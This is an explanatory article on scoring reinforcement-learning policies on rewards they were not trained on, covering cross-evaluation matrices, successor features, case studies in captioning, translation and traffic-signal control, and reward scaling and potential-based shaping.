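# Scoring learned policies on rewards they were not trained on

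## What is measured when a policy is scored on a reward it never saw?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. After each step it receives a reward, a number that rates what just happened, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Once training is over, researchers can score the learned behaviour, called a policy, on a different reward. For example, they can score a robot trained to deliver parcels quickly on how careful it is. Researchers often do this with trained systems, from traffic signals to language models.

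The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on, such as a building, a road network or a game. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) defines a *policy* as a mapping from states of the environment to actions. The policy is usually a neural network. A *reward function* gives a number to each step, and the *return* is the sum of these numbers over an *episode*, which is one complete attempt, such as a delivery or a game.

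Designers often count later rewards for less, which is called *discounting*. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give a simple example of a maze where the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. With γ at 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps gets a return of about 0.84 to 0.86, and a shorter path gives a slightly higher return.

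A *training run* is one complete training from its own random starting point. Patterson and colleagues compare the resulting agent to a single rat in a maze experiment. Agents trained on the same reward differ, as rats of the same breed do, because the agents' networks start from different random weights and are then trained on different experience. An *evaluation episode* is one that researchers run with learning switched off, only to obtain a score. The score directly measures one finished policy, and only indirectly the reward that produced it.

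### The cross-evaluation matrix

Let π_i stand for the policy trained on reward i, and let J_j(π_i) stand for its expected return when reward j does the scoring. Written out:

J_j(π_i) = the average, over episodes that π_i plays, of r_j(0) + γ·r_j(1) + γ²·r_j(2) + …

Here r_j(t) is the number that reward function j gives to step t. Policy i determines which steps occur, and the evaluation reward j only scores them. Setting γ to 1 gives the undiscounted total.

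Suppose a delivery robot can cross a building by two routes. The short route, through a crowded lobby, scores 10 on a speed reward and 2 on a care reward. The long route, through an empty service corridor, scores 3 on speed and 10 on care. A robot trained for speed learns the lobby route, and a robot trained for care learns the corridor route. The two robots' scores on both rewards form a *cross-evaluation matrix*, with one row per training reward and one column per evaluation reward.

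| Trained on | Scored on speed | Scored on care |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 2 |
| Care | 3 | 10 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds each policy's score on the reward it was trained on, which shows whether training worked. A speed-trained robot with a 1 in the top left corner would have learned very little, and the rest of its row would describe a half-trained robot. The entries off the diagonal are the *cross-scores*, here J_care(π_speed) = 2 and J_speed(π_care) = 3.

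A column compares the policies on one reward. On speed, the lobby robot beats the corridor robot by 10 to 3, and the gap of 7 is meaningful because both scores are in the same unit. A row shows one policy's scores on several rewards. These are harder to compare, because a point of speed and a point of care may be in different units, so the two tens on the diagonal are not necessarily equal achievements. The table also doesn't show that speed and care conflict, because it covers only two routes and a third might do well on both.

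Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, built such matrices on a large scale at Google DeepMind. Their system uses language models to write new reward functions as short programs, trains a fresh policy on each one, and then scores every policy on every reward in the population. They call the diagonal scores "self-mastery" and the cross-scores "transferability".

With perfect training, no policy could beat the diagonal entry in a column, which is the score of the policy trained on that column's reward. The diagonal entries are the highest in the delivery table, but real training stops after a fixed budget, and Bolouri and colleagues point out that a policy trained on another reward may then score higher. This happened in their card-playing environment, where a policy trained on a reward named *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* did well on several other objectives and displaced a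 number of specialists from the population. A cross-score above the diagonal entry is therefore a sign that the specialist is under-trained, and its row should not be taken as the best that its reward can produce.

### Scoring in fresh episodes

The most direct way to get a cross-score is to run the finished policy again and add up the second reward as it runs. The robot makes, say, ten deliveries, and a few lines of code total the care points. The same episodes can yield totals for several rewards. Research on agents with multiple objectives has a standard notation for this. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments (2024)*, for example, defines a reward function that returns a list of numbers at each step, one per objective.

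Each entry in the matrix of Bolouri and colleagues is the mean return over ten evaluation episodes. They evaluate each policy–reward pair, so 20 policies and 20 rewards need 400 evaluations, or 4,000 episodes if every pair has its own. Scoring each policy's ten episodes on all 20 rewards would take only 200 episodes, but the same chance events would then affect all the entries in a row. For example, an unusually crowded lobby during those ten deliveries would lower both the robot's speed score and its care score.

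The evaluator also has to choose a discount factor and an episode length. Bolouri and colleagues trained their card-playing policies with γ = 0.95, which reduces a reward fifty steps away to about 8 percent of its value, and then scored them on the undiscounted total. Patterson and colleagues recommend the undiscounted total when the task has no discount and only the learning algorithm uses one. Training episodes in the card environment also ran for up to 500 steps, and evaluation episodes for up to 100. Even the diagonal of that matrix, where each policy is scored on its own reward, therefore measures something slightly different from what training maximised. This does little harm to comparisons within a column, since every policy in it is scored the same way, but a policy that looks mediocre on its own reward may have been trained to maximise a somewhat different total.

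### Re-scoring stored episodes

If the policy's behaviour has already been recorded, new episodes may be unnecessary. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once (2026)* explains why for agents that are given a goal as a command. The commanded goal does not affect how the environment responds to actions, so anyone who has the reward function for another goal can replace each reward in a recorded episode with the one the other goal would have given.

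In training, this trick creates a problem because the recorded data are "off-policy" for the new goal. The actions came from a policy pursuing the old goal, and a policy pursuing the new one would have acted differently. Scoring does not have this problem, because the researcher wants to know how well the old policy's behaviour scores under the new reward, and that behaviour is what was recorded.

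Language-model evaluations work the same way, with the transcript as the record. Inspect is evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scoring Workflow*, part of its documentation, describes how to apply a different scorer to a finished log without generating any text again, and includes an example in which four language models grade the same stored answers. By default, Inspect adds the new scores beside the old ones, which in effect fills in one row of a cross-evaluation matrix.

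Re-scoring fails when the log is missing data required to compute the second reward. If the delivery robot's log records its position and the time but not its contacts, the speed score is easy to recompute, but the care score can't be recovered. Similarly, a recording that stops at step 100 can't be scored on a reward given at step 400.

Some rewards depend on the order of events as well as their content. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning (2022)* studies rewards that "depend on historical information that cannot be recovered from the instantaneous environmental state". A care reward that penalizes the robot only for entering the same room twice is one example. It can be computed from a complete log in the right order, but not from a shuffled collection of single moments.

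For AI agents that use a computer, the missing item is often the computer. These agents commonly work inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, and UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that scorers can also run commands or read files there. Inspect deletes the containers when the task ends, unless the user tells it not to. Suppose a colleague later wants to score whether a program the agent wrote passes a new set of tests. If the log of the agent's messages survives but neither the container nor a copy of its files does, the colleague has to run the agent again.

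*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) stored the experience of up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and Minecraft, 2.1 billion steps in all, and computed several objectives from it afterwards. One was similarity to human play, measured by the overlap between the screens reached by the agent and by human players. Another, input entropy, was higher the more varied the screens were. Across the 26 pairings of agent and game, input entropy had a correlation of 0.89 with human similarity, against 0.67 for the games' own task reward. No agent had to be trained on human similarity or input entropy. A stored record can, however, be too coarse or cover the wrong period.

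To keep the computation manageable, the researchers shrank every screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of grey, so they could not have recovered a reward that depended on finer detail. Their data also covered each agent's whole lifetime, including the early period when a learning agent plays badly. The scores therefore describe a history of learning, whereas a cross-evaluation matrix needs episodes only from the finished policy.

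### Scoring with successor features

Barreto and colleagues describe a method that needs no new episodes and no search through old ones, provided the rewards of interest share a common structure. The researcher first chooses a list of *features*, which are numbers that describe each step, such as the distance covered and the number of bumps. A reward function is *linear* in these features if it is a weighted sum of them. With the same features, one set of weights gives a speed reward and another gives a care reward. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a factory with a stable production line and changing prices, where the quantities produced are the features and the prices are the weights.

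The return is a sum of rewards, and each reward is a weighted sum of features, so we can factor the weights out of the total. To score a policy, we only need its expected discounted sum of each feature and the reward's weights. These sums are the policy's *successor features*, written ψ, and the score on any linear reward with weights w is the dot product ψ·w.

In the delivery example, the two original rewards can serve as the features. The lobby robot then has successor features (10, 2) and the corridor robot has (3, 10). For a new reward that weights speed at 0.7 and care at 0.3, the lobby robot scores 7 + 0.6 = 7.6 and the corridor robot scores 2.1 + 3 = 5.1. With equal weights of 0.5, the corridor robot scores higher, 6.5 to 6. Computing a whole column of the matrix this way takes a few multiplications.

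The idea goes back to the *successor representation* that Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, in which the features mark which state the agent is in. The sums are then expected discounted counts of visits to each state, and the score is the sum of each count times that state's reward. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of scoring "zero-shot policy evaluation" because changing the reward requires no further training.

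The method is exact only when the reward is a weighted sum of the features. No weighted sum of a speed feature and a care feature, for example, gives a bonus that the robot earns only on steps where it is both moving fast and clear of people. Barreto and colleagues note that any reward can be made linear by adding it to the list of features, but then the researcher must know the reward before working out the sums. For a later reward that is not linear in the features, Di Ventura and colleagues describe using the closest linear approximation, so the accuracy of the score depends on how close that approximation is.

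The successor features are usually estimates too, because they are learned from experience. For one learning method, *TD-JEPA (2025)* proves that, under its assumptions, the worst squared error in the scores, over all rewards up to a fixed size, is at most twice the loss that measures error in the learned successor representation. The sums are also discounted, so the dot product can differ from an undiscounted total from fresh episodes even when both are correct. Fresh episodes are the safer choice when the policy is easy to run, and otherwise they provide a check on the dot product.

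Barreto and colleagues also used these scores to choose actions. Their agent compares its stored policies on a new reward and, at each step, takes the action with the highest predicted return under any of them. The result is a new policy, which would need its own row in a cross-evaluation matrix.

### What stays fixed and what changes

All of these methods change only the scoring rule, not the policy or the environment. The robot's network is frozen, the building has the same corridors, and the robot moves the same way whether it is scored on time taken or on collisions.

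The policy and its environment must stay the same when the reward changes, but it is easy to change one by accident. If a new reward also ended the episode whenever the robot touched something, the robot would face a different environment from the one it trained in. Bolouri and colleagues prevent this by not allowing their reward programs to change when an episode ends. If an agent takes its goal as an input, the researcher has to keep the original goal in place while scoring. Giving the agent the new goal would change its behaviour, so the score would be for a different policy.

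Testing policies in new surroundings can produce a very similar-looking table. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained eight driving policies in a highway simulator, each among cars controlled by a different model of human driving. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes among cars controlled by each of eight evaluation models, fitted to separate recordings. Each row is again a policy, but each column is a type of traffic, and the reward is the same throughout.

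A low entry in that table means that the policy performed badly with unfamiliar drivers. This can't explain a low cross-score, because the policy encounters nothing unfamiliar. Jiang and colleagues could also average each row into one overall measure of performance, since every entry was in the same units of reward. Averaging the delivery robot's speed and care scores would mix two units without justification.

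A cross-score measures a by-product of training. The speed-trained robot was never rewarded for care, so its score of 2 on care is a side effect of learning to be fast, as a 9 would have been. Barreto and colleagues assume that old policies may be "mediocre" on a new task.

It also follows that training does not fully determine the score on the unseen reward. Suppose the lobby has a glass display that the robot can pass closely or at a distance without losing time. The speed reward is the same either way, so chance in the training run will determine which habit the robot acquires. Two robots that both score 10 on speed could then score differently on care.

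A cross-evaluation matrix scores each policy without further training, so the score measures how well the behavior it learned from its own reward does on another reward, not what the policy could learn to do. Bolouri and colleagues tested the effect of further training separately. They froze libraries of 15 policies and trained a controller to switch between them on ten new card tasks. After 10,000 episodes, the controller achieved a win rate of 62 percent, counting ties as half, against policies that had trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes.

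## Why do researchers compare policies this way?

Researchers can't tell from a policy's score on its own training reward whether that reward was a good choice. For example, three designers might each train an agent to control the same traffic lights. One uses minus the number of queueing cars as the reward, another uses minus the square of that number, and the third uses the cars' average speed as a fraction of the speed limit. When ten cars are queueing and the average speed is 40 percent of the limit, these rewards are −10, −100 and 0.4. The three agents will have very different returns, and researchers can't use those differences to tell which agent runs the junction best.

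A reader who finds a shorter delay in one traffic signal paper than in another can't tell whether the reward was the cause. Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, point out that traffic papers use different outcome metrics and differ in many other uncontrolled ways.

To compare rewards fairly, researchers train policies on each one under the same conditions, then score all the policies in the same units. Some score every policy on every reward, which gives a cross-evaluation matrix they can use to choose a training reward. Others already know which outcome they care about and score every policy on that alone. More recently, researchers have also used the matrix to find out which rewards teach different behaviours.

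### Scoring every policy on every metric

An image-captioning model writes a sentence about a picture, one word at a time. The network is the policy and each word is an action. The reward comes at the end, when a metric compares the finished caption with captions that people wrote for the same picture. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used four such metrics as training rewards:

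- CIDEr compares the phrases in the two captions and gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the data.
- BLEU-4 is based on the share of the model's phrases, up to four words long, that also occur in the human captions, with a penalty for brevity.
- ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both captions contain in the same order.
- METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and words with the same stem, and combines the share of the model's words that match with the share of the human caption's words that the model covered.

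The researchers began with a model trained only to predict the next word of human captions, then trained it on one metric at a time. At each step the model wrote two captions, one by sampling from its word probabilities and one by always taking the most probable word. Training made the sampled caption's words more likely if it scored higher than the other caption and less likely if it scored lower. The data set had 113,287 training images with five human captions each, and the scores below come from 5,000 other images.

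| Trained on | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 28.6 | 52.3 | 90.9 | 24.1 |
| The same, with beam search | 29.6 | 52.6 | 94.0 | 25.2 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 53.9 | 94.4 | 24.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 24.5 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 54.3 | 106.3 | 25.5 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 51.3 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

On each of the four metrics, the model trained on that metric scored highest, so training worked in all four cases. But the models differed on the metrics they weren't trained on. CIDEr training raised all four scores above the starting model's, and it raised METEOR by 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for training on METEOR itself. METEOR training lowered the other three scores, including a 10.4-point drop on CIDEr, which researchers would have missed if they had looked only at METEOR.

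Rennie and colleagues used the matrix to choose a reward. They also tried training on several metrics at once, but could not beat the overall performance of the model trained on CIDEr alone, so most of their later experiments used CIDEr.

Whether training on BLEU or ROUGE-L improves the METEOR score depends on the baseline. Beam search, which keeps several partial captions at each step instead of committing to the most probable word, raised the starting model's METEOR score from 24.1 to 25.2 with no further training. Training on BLEU or ROUGE-L produced scores above 24.1 but not above 25.2. The starting model without beam search is the like-for-like baseline, because the four trained models wrote their captions without it. But a developer who only wants better captions should compare against the starting model with beam search, which CIDEr training still beats in every column.

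Some of the gaps are also small. The CIDEr row repeats figures that the researchers report elsewhere as the best of four training runs, and they give no spread for the other three rewards. For a larger model trained on CIDEr, the standard deviation over four runs was 0.3 on CIDEr and 0.04 on METEOR. If results from METEOR training vary similarly little, a loss of 10.4 points is not due to chance.

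Zha, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning*, repeated the comparison with a stronger model. The diagonal entries were again the highest, and the METEOR-trained model again did worst on the three other metrics. They also added a column for SPICE, which checks whether a caption mentions the right objects, attributes and relations. The METEOR-trained model scored 22.8 on SPICE, compared with 21.6 for the CIDEr-trained model. Only a model trained on a blend of CIDEr and SPICE did better, with 23.1. METEOR therefore looks like the worst training reward if SPICE is left out, but a rather good one if SPICE is the metric that matters.

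A model trained on a metric does not always score highest on that metric. Zha and colleagues also trained models to write whole paragraphs, using 14,575 training images with only one human paragraph each. On CIDEr, the model trained on BLEU scored 21.12 and the model trained on CIDEr scored 20.94. They concluded that BLEU is the more stable reward when human examples are scarce.

Machine translation researchers had built a larger matrix several years earlier. In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tuned a Chinese-to-English system to 14 versions of the common metrics and scored each result on all 14. They used a tuning method, which they credit to *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003), that searches for the settings that score best on a chosen metric. The search is sensitive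 to its starting points, so they used the same random starting points for every metric.

The system with the best score on a given metric was usually not the one tuned to it. For example, tuning to BLEU with phrases of up to three words gave 32.52 on BLEU-4, while tuning to BLEU-4 itself gave 31.80. The best system was usually tuned to a metric from the same family, though, so tuning to some version of BLEU was still a good idea if BLEU was the test. Metrics that count the edits needed to correct a translation were almost interchangeable. TER agrees better with human judgement than the simpler WER because it counts moving a phrase as a single edit, but the translation system seemed unable to act on that distinction, and so to learn from it.

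This matrix also suggests why training on METEOR worsens other scores so much. Standard METEOR puts far more weight on covering the words of the human translation than on avoiding extra words, so it favours long outputs. The METEOR-tuned system had a TER of 84.74, where lower is better, against 76.75 for the system tuned to BLEU-4. When Cer and colleagues weighted the two parts of METEOR equally, TER fell to 74.94 and BLEU-4 rose from 30.04 to 31.98. The same bias toward length may explain the METEOR row in the captioning table, though Rennie and colleagues did not test this.

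Cer and colleagues then asked people to judge some of the translations. TER correlates well with human judgement when used to grade existing translations, yet people tended to prefer the output of systems tuned to BLEU or a close relative of it. A metric can therefore be good at grading finished work without being the best one to train on. A matrix made up only of automatic metrics could not have shown which metric produced the translations people preferred.

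### Scoring every policy on one shared metric

When the designer already knows which outcome matters, researchers can score every policy on a single metric for that outcome, which need not be one of the training rewards. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues did this for a four-arm junction in Greater Manchester, comparing policies by average waiting time per vehicle.

The researchers built the junction in a traffic simulator and calibrated it with three and a half months of sensor data. The agent chose between a green light for the main road and one for the side roads. Once a light had been green for the minimum time, the agent could extend it by 0.6 seconds, any number of times, or start switching to the other. The researchers changed only the reward and kept the learning algorithm, the network and the sensor inputs the same.

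The twelve rewards fell into five families: queue length, stopped time, time lost by driving below the speed limit, average speed, and throughput, which is the number of vehicles that clear the junction. Some families included a "change" version, which rewards the agent for an improvement since its previous action, or a version adjusted by an estimate of current demand. The researchers trained ten agents on each reward and tested every agent on 300 simulated scenarios, 100 at each of three levels of demand. For each reward, they reported the best of the ten.

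One reference policy was a vehicle-actuated controller of a type common in the UK, which extends a green light while cars keep arriving. The other was a rule that gives the green light to the longest queue. The table gives the average wait in seconds for these two policies and for ten of the twelve rewards.

| Trained on | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, demand-adjusted | 6.13 | 8.22 | 14.33 |
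| Average speed | 6.24 | 8.61 | 14.95 |
| Time lost | 6.79 | 9.23 | 15.84 |
| Queue length | 6.59 | 8.97 | 16.21 |
| Queue length squared | 6.35 | 8.56 | 16.22 |
| Stopped time, demand-adjusted | 6.70 | 9.60 | 17.68 |
| Change in queue length | 6.47 | 8.96 | 18.87 |
| Stopped time | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Change in stopped time | 7.15 | 16.59 | 29.21 |
| Throughput | 28.02 | 51.16 | 55.72 |
| *Longest queue first (untrained)* | 6.32 | 9.51 | 21.33 |
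| *Vehicle-actuated (untrained)* | 8.70 | 14.76 | 27.90 |

At low demand, policies trained on most of the rewards perform almost equally well, and the simple longest-queue rule also does well. The choice of reward matters much more at high demand, when slightly more traffic arrives than the junction can serve. There, training on demand-adjusted speed gave an average wait of 14.33 seconds, about half that of the vehicle-actuated controller. Training on stopped time gave 26.27 seconds, even though stopped time is also the final metric.

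This is possible because the training reward and the final metric weight waiting time differently. The metric is the average stopped time per vehicle over the 30-minute episode, with every second of waiting counted equally. The training reward is the negative of the waiting time that vehicles at the junction have accumulated since the agent's last action, and the learning algorithm discounts it by a factor of 0.8 per action. A delay ten actions away therefore counts for about 11 percent as much as an immediate one, even if those actions are all 0.6-second extensions and the delay is only six seconds away. A change of lights takes much longer but is also a single action, so the weight on a future delay depends on how many decisions come before it as well as how soon it occurs.

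Discounting can't be the whole explanation, because the speed rewards had the same discount. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest two others. First, speed and queue length describe the junction at one moment, whereas stopped time depends on what happened earlier, so it fits less well with a learning method designed for problems where the current state contains everything relevant. Second, unlike a speed reward, a stopped-time reward does not penalise the agent for cars that creep forward in a jam. The researchers did not test either explanation separately.

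A result in their table suggests that the difficulty lies partly in learning. Dividing the stopped-time reward by estimated demand cut the wait at high demand from 26.27 to 17.68 seconds. If demand is roughly constant during an episode, this division shrinks all the rewards by the same factor and leaves the best policy unchanged. The improvement would then have to come from easier learning or from luck in the training runs.

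The change-in-queue reward allows a cleaner version of this argument. Suppose the queue is q₀ at the start and q₁, q₂, … after each action. The queue reward after action t is −qₜ, and the change reward is qₜ₋₁ − qₜ. When we add up the discounted change rewards, each later queue qₜ appears twice: once as the new queue, with weight −γ^(t−1), and once as the old queue, with weight +γ^t. The two combine to −(1 − γ)·γ^(t−1), so over a long episode:

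return on the change reward = q₀ + (1 − γ) × return on the queue reward

The agent cannot control the starting queue, and 1 − γ is a positive constant, here 0.2, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A perfect learner would do equally well with either. But in the experiment, the queue reward gave a wait of 16.21 seconds at high demand, and the change reward gave 18.87 seconds. Two rewards with the same goal can get different scores because a shared metric measures how well a particular algorithm learned from each reward.

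The comparison also showed that rewards based on the change in delay, which seven earlier studies had used, were among the worst in Manchester. Change in time lost, which is not in the table above, gave a wait of 22.54 seconds at high demand. This result covers only one junction and one learning algorithm, but the reward was the only thing that differed in the test.

In the published results, the rows for queue length and demand-adjusted time lost are identical in every figure, including the measures of spread, probably because of a copying error. The queue row is more likely to be correct, since the researchers write that the plain queue reward did marginally better than the squared one at high demand, and the figures match this (16.21 against 16.22). The result for demand-adjusted time lost is therefore best treated as missing.

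The same design can show how much each part of a reward contributes. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained an agent for a junction in Kuwait on a reward that combined a bonus for each vehicle that gets through, a penalty for queues and a penalty for waiting. He then trained further agents with one or both penalties removed. Comparing their training returns would have been misleading, because removing a penalty raises the total for any given behaviour. On the shared metric of average delay, the full reward gave 27.8 seconds per vehicle, compared with 30.7 without the waiting penalty, 32.7 without the queue penalty and 76.6 without either. A fixed timetable gave 49.1 seconds, so the agent trained without either penalty did worse than the timetable.

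That last agent was trained only on throughput, as was the worst agent in Manchester. In a separate test, Alsaqabi found that three controllers with average delays from 27 to 51 seconds each served about 36,200 vehicles in a day. Nearly every car gets through eventually, so total throughput hardly distinguishes a good controller from a bad one. His figures are averages over five random seeds, but he lists these as evaluation seeds, so the figures for each reward may come from a single trained agent.

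### Using the matrix as a map of behaviour

In the captioning and traffic studies, people wrote the rewards and wanted to find the best one. Habitats, a system by Bolouri and colleagues, invents its own rewards and has to identify which ones teach the agent something new. It relies on the cross-scores of the trained policies rather than the text of the reward programs, because two very different programs can produce the same behaviour.

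The matrix first decides which rewards to keep. In the notation used earlier, where J_j(π_i) is the score of policy i on reward j, a reward i survives with its policy if both of these hold:

- J_i(π_i) ≥ J_i(π_k) for every policy k in the population
- J_i(π_i) > J_i(π_random), where π_random chooses its actions at random

The first condition removes a reward if a policy trained on something else scores higher on it. For example, it would have removed BLEU-4 from the Chinese translation matrix, because the system tuned to three-word BLEU scored higher on it. The second condition removes rewards from which the agent learned nothing useful. Each score is an average over a limited number of episodes, so the rule can also discard a reward when the policies being compared actually perform equally well.

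Two further measures describe the population as a whole. Both use a rescaled matrix, in which the lowest score in each column becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. *Specialist quality* is the average of the diagonal. It equals 1 if every policy is the best on its own reward. *Behavioural diversity* compares the rows. If s_i is the row of rescaled scores for policy i, the distance between two policies is one minus the cosine of the angle between their rows:

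distance(i, k) = 1 − (s_i · s_k) / (|s_i| |s_k|)

Behavioural diversity is the average of this distance over all pairs of policies. It is 0 when all the policies have the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and close to 1 when each does well only where the others do badly.

In the captioning matrix, for example, all four trained models have a specialist quality of 1 because each is the best on its own metric. The BLEU-trained and ROUGE-L-trained models have similar rows, only 0.05 apart. The METEOR-trained model has the lowest score on all three other metrics, so its rescaled row is (0, 0, 0, 1), and its distance from the ROUGE-L-trained model is 1. The average distance over all six pairs is about 0.47, but the three pairs without the METEOR-trained model average only 0.10. By this measure, training on the four metrics produced roughly two kinds of behaviour.

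Habitats uses the measures to decide what to try next. A language model called the Planner receives the matrix and both summary numbers. It is instructed to propose radical changes if quality is high and diversity is low, and simpler rewards if quality is low and diversity is high. A second language model, the Mutator, turns the proposals into code. For a simulated two-legged runner called Cheetah, the Planner proposed a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop", and the agent learned to run backwards from the resulting reward. With other rewards, it learned to crawl on its belly or jump on the spot.

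Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler methods. Direct mutation modifies the surviving rewards without a Planner, and independent generation writes each new reward from scratch. The researchers ran each method three times with different random seeds in the card environment and three simulated-robot environments. The table shows the averages for the final populations.

| Method | Specialist quality | Behavioural diversity |
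|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Direct mutation | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Independent generation | 0.75 | 0.16 |

The lead in quality is weak and comes entirely from Cart-Pole, a task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, where Habitats scored 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.36 over three runs. In each of the other three environments, one of the simpler methods had higher final quality. Direct mutation was also ahead when the researchers averaged quality over all generations instead of using only the last.

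Habitats' lead in diversity is more consistent, with the highest final figure in all four environments, but the spread is wide here too. In the card environment, Habitats scored 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.20, against 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.27 for direct mutation. Habitats also led, by a smaller margin, on a simpler count of the policies that clearly beat random play and had distinct rows after rounding. The final card populations contained an average of 26.0 such policies for Habitats, 23.3 for direct mutation and 23.7 for independent generation.

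The problem of units also affects comparisons of diversity between methods, because each method creates its own rewards and so has a matrix with different columns. A population can have a low diversity score because its policies behave alike, or because its rewards don't capture how they differ. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that the measure describes each population using that population's own rewards and does not compare populations on a common set.

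The common test used the ten card tasks mentioned earlier, which none of the methods had seen. After 10,000 episodes, the Habitats library of 15 policies had a win rate of 62 percent, compared with 53 percent for a library of the same size from direct mutation and 47 percent for one from independent generation. After 5,000 episodes, however, direct mutation was slightly ahead of Habitats, at 48 percent to 47.

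## How can scores on different rewards be put on one scale?

The delivery robots' speed and care scores are in different units, which designers choose fairly freely. A designer who awards 1,000 points for a fast delivery instead of 10 still wants the same behaviour, so a sound comparison should give the same result for both.

### Multiplying by a number or adding a constant

If the designer multiplies the speed reward by 100, the robots' speed scores change from 10 and 3 to 1,000 and 300, because a return is a sum of rewards and any positive multiplier changes all the returns by the same factor. The lobby robot is still ahead on speed, but its lead grows from 7 to 700. The multiplier also affects the totals when someone adds up each robot's scores across rewards. Before the change, the lobby robot's total was 12 and the corridor robot's was 13. After it, the totals are 1,002 and 310, and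 the lobby robot appears far better.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step also preserves the ranking if all episodes have the same length. With 5 extra points per step and 20 steps per episode, every undiscounted return rises by 100. The speed scores become 110 and 103, and the gap is still 7 points. But the lobby robot's score, which was 233 percent higher than the corridor robot's, is now only 7 percent higher. A percentage difference therefore means little on a reward whose zero point is arbitrary.

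When episodes differ in length, adding a constant to the reward at every step can reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose an agent in a maze receives −1 per step until it finds the exit. A 10-step route scores −10 and a 30-step route scores −30. If we add 2 to the reward at every step, the scores become 10 and 30. The slower route now scores higher, and the best policy is to avoid the exit.

This problem arises when a system learns its reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally, so the choices contain no information about the constant. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that a standard method of this kind may learn a reward whose best policies are wrong when episodes can vary in length.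 One remedy, described in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever with a reward of zero. Another common practice is to make all episodes the same length.

Hand-written rewards can have the same fault. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus on every step can favour policies that delay the end of an episode. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate with each step, though it can still change which behaviour scores best.

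### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add bonuses to guide a learner towards a distant goal, a practice called *reward shaping*. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an early failure. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

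Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a type of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. A step from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses about as much when it moves back. To see the effect on a whole episode, let Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂, … be the potentials of the states that the agent visits. The discounted sum of the bonuses is

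(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ₁ and the second contributes −γΦ₁, so they cancel. The same happens to every later potential except the last. This is called *telescoping*, and after N steps it leaves

sum of bonuses = γ^N·Φ_N − Φ₀

If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, γ^N·Φ_N shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ₀, which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

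In an endless discounted task, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show that a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds c to every step. They also define a distance between rewards, called EPIC, that potential-based shaping and positive scaling leave unchanged. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give the full rule for endless discounted tasks in a given environment. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by positive scaling, by potential-based shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average.

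The rule also explains why the queue and change-in-queue rewards in Manchester rank policies in the same order. If the potential is minus the queue length, the change-in-queue reward equals the queue reward multiplied by 1 − γ, plus a shaping bonus.

The guarantee covers the ranking of finished policies, not how easily an agent learns. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid containing lava. Agents learned faster with a potential based on walking distance to the goal than with no shaping, but a potential based on straight-line distance had no detectable benefit.

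### Finite episodes and mismatched discounts

In a finite episode, the final state's potential may not be 0. Suppose two robots have undiscounted returns of 5 and 4. Every state has a potential of 0 except the room where the second robot finishes, which has a potential of 3. With γ at 1, the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the starting one, which is 0 for the first robot and 3 for the second. Their returns become 5 and 7, which reverses their ranking. If the episode had continued, the second robot would have lost those 3 points when it left the room.

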